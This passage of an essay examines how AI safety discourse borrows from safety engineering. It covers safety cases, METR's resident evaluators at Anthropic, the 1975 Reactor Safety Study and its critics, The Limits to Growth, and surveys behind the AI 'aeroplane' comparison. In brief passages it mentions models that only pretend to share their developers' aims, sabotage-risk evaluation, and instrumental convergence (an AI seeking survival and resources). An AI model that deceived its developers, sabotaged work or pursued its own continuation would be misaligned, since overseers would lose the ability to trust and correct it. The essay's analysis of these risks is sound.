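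Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI developers should agree on common standards for particular dangers, as carmakers have done with their own version of Safety Integrity Levels. They acknowledge that some safety engineers have long had doubts about those levels as well.

### Why people called it "AI safety"

David Krueger, a researcher who worries about extinction from AI and was a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, believes that his community adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy. Talk of machines wiping out humanity sounded eccentric, but "AI safety" also covered ordinary problems that people took seriously, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Christiano wrote with Amodei and others, as an example.

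Krueger thinks this partly worked, to the point that some people who called themselves AI safety researchers had no particular interest in extinction, and others had to invent the term "AI existential safety" to say what they meant. More recently, "AI safety" has again become shorthand for the danger of extinction, though people still use it more broadly.

His account is one man's recollection, but he belongs to the community he describes and has no obvious reason to make its choice of name look tactical. It supports the charge that the community borrowed respectability from engineering, though it doesn't show that anyone was pretending to work on safety, since a robot that damages things while cleaning a room is a real safety problem.

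The label has also caused problems for engineers. Khlaaf and West quote U.S. Vice President J. D. Vance, who said in 2025 that the AI future would be won by building things like reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." Power plants are reliable in large part because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and West blame AI researchers for separating the word "safety" from that work, though Vance might have said the same anyway.

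### What companies say about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the word "safety". They searched the companies' websites for seven terms, including "safety", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents by July 2025, mostly news updates or opinion pieces. Two of the researchers coded samples separately and compared results until their categories were stable, and then one of them coded all 75 documents. The researchers looked at what the companies discussed and how the companies made themselves sound authoritative.

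The companies described safety as a responsibility they shared with users, governments and civil society, but they were much vaguer about who would be accountable if a model did harm. They also often compared AI with older technologies. Anthropic defended model testing by citing radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. Google cited Asilomar and the Outer Space Treaty as examples of how scientists and countries had handled earlier technologies.

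These comparisons fit poorly with what the companies have asked of governments. Nuclear operators and airlines work under detailed rules and cannot turn inspectors away. Anthropic called for regulation but wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. But Google also wrote that letting companies alone set the standards for some uses of AI would be "undemocratic", which is close to Khlaaf and West's view.

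De and colleagues did not compare these websites with those of companies in other industries. Airlines probably don't write much on their websites about who is to blame for a crash either, but aviation law covers that. The study is good evidence of how AI companies present themselves to the public, but weaker evidence of how carefully they test their models.

### Can a comparison teach through differences?

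Hatz defends nuclear comparisons even where AI and nuclear technology differ. She found the 43 works by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language publications that linked AI to terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checking the works those publications cited. She sorted them into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

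Some of the lessons do depend on differences or failures. One of her sources concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a treaty that locks in one country's lead. Another source uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving safety research until just before the most powerful AI arrives. If ideas leak as quickly as they did in the 1940s, competitors will be close behind, leaving little time for that research.

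Hatz's method favours her conclusion somewhat. Her review included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so it probably left out writers who had decided the comparison was useless. Even so, the two lessons above are sensible, and neither depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons.

But this doesn't answer Khlaaf and West, who object to developers using an engineering term to suggest that a product meets an engineering standard. A historian who compares AI treaties with the Baruch Plan isn't vouching for any product. Even if much of Hatz's review is right, "safety case" is just as misleading on a company's website.

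Feakins and colleagues give a better reply. They share many of Khlaaf and West's complaints but think AI developers can fix the problem by borrowing more from safety engineering. They doubt that all the mathematical methods will transfer, because large AI models are too complex and unpredictable. But developers can still list hazards, record what they did about each one, and say who accepted the remaining risk.

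Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced model that covers two dangers: that the model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, the sketch sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards. It often has "X%" in place of results. The structure of a safety case carries over to AI quite easily, but somebody still has to supply the numbers and decide how large X must be.

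### Anthropic's resident examiners

A borrowed method stays rigorous only if the borrower can fail and failure has consequences. Outside review helps because an outside reviewer might reject the work.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In October Anthropic said it had started doing this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and likened the evaluators to resident bank examiners. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

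According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. The arrangement lets METR's staff see that material and share their assessment with the public. METR (2025) had done something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. It concluded that Anthropic's cuts to the public version were justified on balance, which ordinary readers had no way to check.

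Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic would have no veto over what METR published. The first big test came three weeks later, with METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, and had taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

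METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also insisted on the right to disclose such cuts, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

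Readers of that assessment still have to take its conclusion largely on trust, but they are trusting METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, though the size of the improvement depends on METR's independence. SE Gyges (2026) flatly concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

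Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and the agency that sends them can fine the bank or order it to stop an activity. Gyges goes further and writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, counts against that, since a company trying to avoid scrutiny would hardly want a report that begins with how much had been cut. METR also tells the public more than American bank examiners do, since their findings are generally confidential by law.

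Bank examiners also have the advantage of a legal minimum for the capital a bank must hold. An examiner who finds too little can say that the bank has failed to meet the requirement and must raise more. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but no law sets a limit on that rate.

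## Two MIT-led studies of the 1970s and what their critics found

METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its assessment of Anthropic, but outside critics of two famous 1970s studies could publish theirs. Their findings show how much an institution's name can hide. People at MIT led both studies. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 reassured Americans about nuclear power, while the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* warned that the world economy could collapse within a century.

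MIT's engineers had earned their reputation by building things. But no American nuclear power plant had yet released a large amount of radioactivity, and the world economy had never collapsed, so nobody at MIT could have had a track record of predicting either.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its officials hoped to persuade Americans that a reactor accident was highly improbable, but for most of the 1960s they had neither the data nor an accepted method to show it, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Tom Wellock explains in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Congress would also soon have to decide whether to renew a law that limited what companies had to pay after an accident.

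The commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering. He proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combine them, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The resulting study was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new agency that had taken over regulation in January 1975, published the final *Reactor Safety Study* later that year. The study's Executive Summary stressed that Rasmussen of MIT had directed the work independently. But he was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an AEC employee ran the project from day to day, and the team worked mainly at AEC headquarters. About 60 people worked on the study, which cost about $4 million. MIT's name reflected one professor's judgement, and nothing suggests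 that the institute itself checked the results. The team also credited many of its methods to the Defense Department and NASA.

Rasmussen's team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, so every path ends in a safe shutdown or some kind of accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, such as emergency cooling, and works backward to all the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

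Fault trees let engineers estimate how likely a system is to fail, even if it has never failed, because parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough to count. If the system fails only when two parts fail together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. If either failure alone is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities to get an approximate figure.

### Two pumps

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails once in 100 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times.

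Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. That cause strikes once in 1,000 times. The pumps can still fail separately at the same moment, but this adds little:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

Both pumps now fail together about once in 925 times, roughly eleven times as often as before. A third pump would cut the failure rate to one in a million if all the failures were independent, but with the shared cause the rate only falls to about one in 1,000.

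The sociologist John Downer studies this problem in aviation. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), he argues that regulators who count on backups predict imperfectly how much the backups will help. He begins with a British Airways jumbo jet that flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia on June 24, 1982, and lost all four engines. The chance of four independent engine failures on one flight is negligible, but these engines had all taken in the same ash. The pilots restarted them in time to land.

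### One chance in 200, or a meteorite

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, so the chance of a core melting somewhere in the country would be one in 200 each year. The team thought most of these accidents would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity or the weather would carry it away from people.

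The estimates for disasters were far smaller. The team estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and noted that a meteorite was equally likely to do so. For a person living near a reactor, it estimated a one-in-five-billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

The meteorite comparison became the most famous part of the study, but the same calculations could have given the public a much less reassuring impression. A one in 200 chance of a core melt each year amounts to a 12% chance that at least one American reactor core would melt within 25 years.

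The comparison also left out most of the deaths a reactor accident would cause, because the charts counted only people who would die soon afterward. The team estimated that a core melt so severe that a given reactor would have one only every million years would kill fewer than ten people quickly. Another table put the later toll at about 170 cancers a year, most of them over the following few decades. The team explained that it had no figures for the delayed effects of fires and earthquakes, so it compared only quick deaths. That was consistent, but delayed deaths make up a much larger share of the toll from radiation than from earthquakes.

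Rasmussen's team cautioned that there was no way to prove it had considered every possible accident, and wrote that society at large should judge whether the risk was acceptable. The commission was less restrained in its press release, calling the report "a soundly based and impressive work".

### The other MIT professor

The study's best-known critics also came from MIT. Henry Kendall, a physics professor there, had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned on reactor safety. In 1974 he and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at an aircraft manufacturer, reviewed a draft of the study for the Union and the Sierra Club. They put the risk of an accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the draft's estimate, according to *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974).

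The Union's chairman said that the aerospace industry had tried the same techniques and found that they could not predict accidents. This was a good reply to the mention of NASA, since a method's origin in the space programme recommends it only if it worked there. Another member said that the Rasmussen study's authors depended on the nuclear industry for their "bread and butter". The critics complained that the study's uncertainties "dwindled and vanished" whenever officials summarised it for the public. MacKenzie later found the same pattern in figures for missile accuracy.

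The Union published a fuller critique, *The risks of nuclear power reactors*, whose authors included Kendall, Hubbard and Minor (1977). Hubbard and Minor were among the engineers who had left General Electric in 1976. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reported the group's forecast that a large nuclear programme could lead to over 14,000 deaths from accidents before 2000. Kendall expected between one and three major accidents by then. A Harvard physicist who had advised the regulator replied that Rasmussen's study probably overstated the consequences of an accident, partly because it assumed unusually bad weather.

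No American reactor accident killed thousands of people before 2000, but that doesn't refute the Union's forecast. The forecast allowed for as many as 1,000 reactors, and the country ended up with about 100. Much of the expected toll also came from unlikely disasters. The group thought there might be a 1% chance of an accident that killed nearly 100,000 people, which adds almost 1,000 deaths to the expected toll even though the most likely number is zero. But the Union's figure was no easier to check than Rasmussen's.

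Anyone who wanted to defer to MIT now had to choose between two of its professors. Rasmussen's field was closer to the subject. Kendall was a particle physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for experiments that revealed quarks, and that work gave him no special knowledge of reactor equipment such as valves. He was more independent of the nuclear industry than Rasmussen, though he was also a committed critic of it.

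### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was relying too heavily on the study. At his urging, the commission appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no side. The group acknowledged that it had no biologist and no expert on human error.

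Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether Rasmussen's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that he had greatly understated the uncertainty. His team had claimed that the estimate was accurate to within a factor of five. The reviewers thought this range was too narrow, though they could not say how wide it should be.

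Their most damaging example concerned control rods, which operators push into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred disabled all three rods, they would fail together once in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these extremes, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

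√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

That procedure gave one failure in a billion. An ordinary average of the two extremes would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. Nobody had any evidence for preferring one average to the other, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

This error affected the overall result less than it might seem. Other staff at the regulator later estimated how often a reactor's whole shutdown system would fail, based on a German test that had found one out of order. Their figure was only four or five times higher than Rasmussen's. The control rod calculation attracted so much criticism partly because the mistake was easy to state mathematically, whereas arguments about engineering judgement tended to end with each side calling the other wrong.

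The reviewers also found errors that made reactors look more dangerous. For example, the team had "smoothed" some of its results by adding a tenth of the probability of neighbouring categories, which raised the estimated risk for no good reason. The reviewers remarked that there would have been an outcry if the smoothing had lowered the estimate.

In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many supposedly separate safety systems, and after five and a half hours the last four valves that relieved pressure in the reactor stopped working. Rasmussen's team later calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner, using a formula for parts that fail at random. The formula didn't apply, because the valves ran on compressed air and had stopped when the tank ran out. The reviewers pointed out that the same formula would give a car that goes 250 miles on a tank of petrol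 a fair chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

Few outsiders could have spotted such problems, because the report was nearly a foot thick and, in the reviewers' word, "inscrutable". Thirty pages on shared failures appeared twice, and an appendix referred readers to both places with no note that the text was identical. The reviewers were especially critical of the Executive Summary, the only part that most people read, because they found its tone soothing and thought it described the study poorly.

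On January 18, 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff to stop sending out the study without the review attached. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment wherever there was enough data, as the reviewers had recommended.

Five days later Lewis, Udall, Kendall and an executive from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse appeared together on television in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. Kendall said the review had demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. Lewis said that reactors were no less safe than people had thought, but that experts were less sure how safe they were. Both statements were fair. Kendall also said that nobody could now rule out that reactors were "genuinely unsafe", though he admitted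 this might not be true. The review had shown that a reassuring estimate was unreliable, but not that an alarming one was correct.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the regulator's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity got out.

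The accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and operator errors contributed heavily to the risk of a core meltdown, and the accident involved both. Officials had been quoting the study's least reliable number and neglecting this finding, which was its most useful result. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect it.

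American plants had by then run for roughly 350 reactor-years. If the team's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of a melt in that time was less than 2%. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance was about 8%. One accident can't settle which rate is right, but it should make anyone doubt the lower rate.

The worldwide record since then supports the same conclusion. Five large commercial reactors have suffered core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. But that tsunami was the kind of shared cause that makes backups fail together.

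### What aircraft can and cannot prove

Regulators predict that new airliners will almost never fail catastrophically, and they are usually right. People who defend calculated safety can point to this record, but Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the success does not carry over to reactors.

Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long, so no test programme could show that an airliner meets this standard. According to Downer, engineers rely on experience instead. Each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown many millions of hours and whose failures investigators have studied in detail. The calculated failure rate is right largely because this experience has already helped engineers eliminate most unexpected failures.

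The world has only a few hundred reactors, with many different designs, and serious accidents are too rare to teach engineers much. Aviation's record is evidence that learning from long service works, so it can't support a reactor estimate made without such experience, even if the mathematics is the same. In his book *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence.

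Even with an excellent safety record, flying stays safe only while manufacturers keep doing what earned that record. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that people would probably have died if the seats beside the panel had been occupied.

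Lewis and colleagues defended the method on the ground that event and fault trees are simply logic, and blamed the study's problems on poor data and bad statistics. They also defended using expert opinion where data was missing. They observed that the final odds at a racetrack are just the opinions of people who know horses, yet match the results remarkably well over many races. But reactor experts hardly ever get a result to learn from, whereas racing experts get several a day. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record could prove.

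The nuclear industry's research institute also defended Rasmussen's figures. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that they were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Electricity companies fund the institute, which is a reason to be wary of that conclusion. One of the institute's staff had also served on the Lewis review, which could not determine whether the figures were too high or too low.

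The best reply to the critics is that engineers can use the method without believing the final number. Rasmussen's team found that one valve arrangement was the largest source of risk in one type of reactor, and operators fixed it. An analyst doesn't need to know the exact chance of a disaster to see that one weakness is much worse than another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement when it makes rules.

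Analysts can also learn from accidents that nearly happened. In 1982 the regulator published a study that screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 events that significantly raised the risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Such events give reactor engineers some of the experience that Downer thinks they lack, though someone still has to estimate how close each one came to disaster.

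Some of the old problems have lasted. In a later critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that risk studies assumed ageing did no damage, reactor vessels could not fail, and workers made far fewer mistakes than operating records showed. The Union is a long-standing critic of the industry, but anyone can check these assumptions against plant records.

### A computer model of the world

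*The Limits to Growth* also had a sponsor that wanted to influence the public. The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about the world's long-term future, commissioned the research in 1970. Jay Forrester, a professor at MIT's management school, gave the group its method. He had led the construction of Whirlwind, an early digital computer, and helped invent the magnetic memory that most computers used for the next two decades. He then simulated companies and cities, and sketched a model of the whole world called World2. His colleague Dennis Meadows led the team that expanded it into World3, and Donella Meadows, a biophysicist, was the book's lead author.

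World3 tracks population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. Flows raise or lower the level of each, as births and deaths do for population. The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100. At each step, the computer calculates the flows from the current levels, then uses them to update the levels.

Some of the flows reinforce themselves. Factories produce goods, part of the output goes into building more factories, and industry grows exponentially. Resource depletion eventually stops this growth. In the model, extraction takes only 5% of industrial capital while most of the world's resources remain. As the best deposits run out, that share rises, reaching half when 30% of the resources are left. Industry then has too little left to replace worn-out machines. Output falls, farms lose their fertiliser and equipment, and population falls some time later.

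In the "standard run", the team assumed that the world had enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. If use grows by 3% a year, that supply lasts about 72 years, and twice as much lasts about 94. When the team doubled the resources in the model, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

*The Limits to Growth* described its aim as exploring how the world system tends to behave, and did not claim to predict exact dates. It concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. It gave no probability for this, so it contained no risk estimate.

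Some later critics unfairly mocked the book, claiming it had predicted that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table that shows how long known reserves would last if use kept growing and nobody found any more. The same table shows that five times the known oil reserves would last 50 years.

### MIT and the computer

The book came out in March 1972 with an event at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, and it sold millions of copies in about 30 languages. Newspapers emphasized that the forecast came from a computer at MIT. Few readers then had used a computer, and many assumed that its answers were more objective than a person's.

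Three economists who reviewed the book for *The New York Times* thought the model's "imposing apparatus of computer technology and systems jargon" made arbitrary assumptions sound scientific. Christopher Freeman, an economist at the University of Sussex, called undue trust in computer models "computer fetishism". A computer can work out the consequences of hundreds of equations faster and more reliably than any person, but doing so doesn't show that the equations are true.

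MIT's reputation was a poor guide to whether the model's assumptions were sound. Forrester had built computers and understood feedback better than almost anyone, but the model depended on how much ore was in the ground, how birth rates respond to income, and how fast farmers and engineers would improve their methods. He had no comparable record in geology, demography or economics. Most readers could not check the assumptions themselves, because the team did not publish its full technical report until 1974, two years after *The Limits to Growth*.

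### What critics found when they changed the assumptions

Freeman and his colleagues at Sussex ran the model themselves and published the results in 1973 in a book titled *Models of Doom* in the United States. They changed one main assumption. The MIT team had let population and industry grow exponentially but technology improve only in single steps, for example by cutting pollution from each factory to a quarter of its earlier level. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any single improvement. The Sussex group let technology improve a little every year, by one or two per cent in some runs, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

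Suppose demand for goods still grows by 3% a year, but manufacturers use 4% less material for each product every year. Total use then falls by about 1% a year, and the world never uses more than about 90 years' worth of the 250-year supply of resources, so a single assumption about the future rate of invention is enough to remove the disaster.

The MIT team replied that the Sussex group was treating technology as free and limitless. Factories need time and money to install pollution controls, and nobody can go on halving the metal in a car forever. The objection is reasonable, but it does not make the original assumption right. The two groups disagreed about how fast technology would improve and for how long, and running the computer model could not settle that.

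The Yale economist William Nordhaus made a more basic complaint in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), a review of Forrester's earlier model, World2. He counted 43 variables and found that Forrester had not based any of them on real data. He also objected that the model had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so miners look for more and manufacturers switch to a cheaper metal such as aluminium. Because Nordhaus was reviewing World2, some of his criticisms do not apply directly to World3.

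Nordhaus also argued that in Forrester's model people had more children as they grew richer, whereas birth rates in real countries usually fall. Forrester and two colleagues replied that he had taken one relationship out of the model and compared it with data that reflected several at once. They had a point about the comparison, but they did not answer his complaint about the lack of data. Returning to the subject in 1992, Nordhaus concluded that growth depended on whether technology improved fast enough to offset dwindling resources, and that only evidence could settle the question.

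Economists have their own blind spot about pollution. Prices encourage people to save copper because its owners charge for it, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so a factory can usually emit carbon dioxide for free. The Sussex critics and Nordhaus weakened the book's argument about running out of materials more than its argument about pollution. Nordhaus later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change.

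### Fifty years of data

In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared the model with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted fairly well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, who worked at the accounting firm KPMG, compared newer data with four scenarios. The best fits were a scenario in which the world has twice the resources originally assumed and pollution causes a collapse, and one in which rapid technical progress prevents a steep collapse but growth still stops.

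*Vice* reported Herrington's study under the headline "MIT Predicted in 1972 That Society Will Collapse This Century". MIT had made no such prediction. Five decades later, the headline still attributed one team's work to the university, and it omitted the scenario in which society does not collapse.

These comparisons support the warning less than they appear to. Until about 2020, the main scenarios all show population and industry growing, as would almost any sensible forecast made in 1972. The scenarios differ mainly in what happens afterwards. A model can therefore match 50 years of growth without giving any reason to trust its forecast of a collapse. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 to fit recent data and still got a collapse, but they kept the structure that the critics had disputed.

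The model got some important things right. Population and industry kept growing for decades, and pollution has turned out to be a more urgent problem than a shortage of metals. But readers could not have learned from MIT's name that the collapse in the 1972 study depended on an assumption about technology, or that Rasmussen's team had averaged two guesses about control rods in the 1975 study. Both facts came out only when somebody redid the calculations. MIT's name was also attached to Rasmussen's valuable finding about small leaks, which the regulator neglected until a reactor melted.

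## Comparing AI to an unsafe aeroplane and the surveys behind the comparison

Rasmussen's critics could redo his calculations, but the best-known comparison in the AI debate is not based on a calculation. It likens AI to an aeroplane whose own engineers think it may crash, which gives a number from an opinion survey the credibility of one of the world's safest industries.

### From the boarding gate to Boeing

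In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They wrote that half of more than 700 leading AI researchers had put the chance of human extinction, or something like it, at 10% or higher. Yuval Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. When Raskin made the same comparison in a television interview, the presenter, Lester Holt, answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to a transcript posted as *Video Link*.

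The comparison came back in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that "the next generation of aircraft" had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. The Boeing official stands in for Hubinger.

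The new version is more accurate in two ways. Hubinger works for a company that builds the most advanced models, whereas the survey behind the 2023 version went to people who had published conference papers, many of whom had never worked on such a model. The new version also places the danger in future systems, as Hubinger does. But it relies on one engineer instead of half of them, and the passenger's decision no longer makes much sense because doubts about the next generation of aircraft are no reason to avoid flying on a current one.

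People can refuse to board an unsafe aeroplane, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill those who had refused to use it. Neither version of the comparison mentions this difference, so on this point both understate the case for caution.

### The survey behind the 10%

The 2023 figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts is a research group led by Katja Grace, who also wrote MIRI's report on Asilomar. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

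Far fewer than 738 people answered the question that matches the essay's claim. AI Impacts asked everyone how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, and then gave random groups differently worded questions about extinction. It ran a larger survey in 2023 with an extra version of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report both sets of results:

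| What the question asked about | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
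| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Only the question about losing control had a median of 10% in 2022, and 162 people answered it. AI Impacts chose them at random from the survey's respondents, so the small number makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The "half" figure could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low.

The medians are odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due to chance, or that a specific story seems more plausible than a general one. The 2023 survey produced the same difference with many more people, but the last column shows that the answers differed only slightly. Respondents like round numbers, so a difference of four percentage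 points in the share who said 10% or more, from 47% to 51%, was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

"Half of researchers say at least 10%" and "the median researcher says 5%" are both fair summaries of nearly the same opinions. Harari and colleagues used the more alarming one. They could also have reported that a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a critique of the comparison, notes that 110 people, a fifth of those who answered, put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or more.

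Unlike a question about a plane crash, the survey questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could leave everyone alive. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the surveys, concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction. Most of the questions also had no deadline, whereas a flight is over in a few hours.

### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

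More than four-fifths of the researchers contacted did not reply, so those who did may have been unusually worried. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought the questions assumed an existential-risk view of AI.

Grace has a good answer to the simplest form of this complaint, that people devoted to AI safety created the result. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, didn't mention risk, and offered payment. About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction. The researchers who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as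 everyone else.

That last finding seems to weaken the aeroplane comparison. People who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same answer as everyone else, so the answer doesn't seem to draw on much special knowledge. A passenger would want to hear from engineers who had studied crashes. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

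In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested what AI experts knew about their field's main arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academic researchers. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also try to survive and gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal, and it is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI to become dangerous. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and a third for the alignment problem itself.

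Field's abstract makes the gap look even wider, because it says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In his results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

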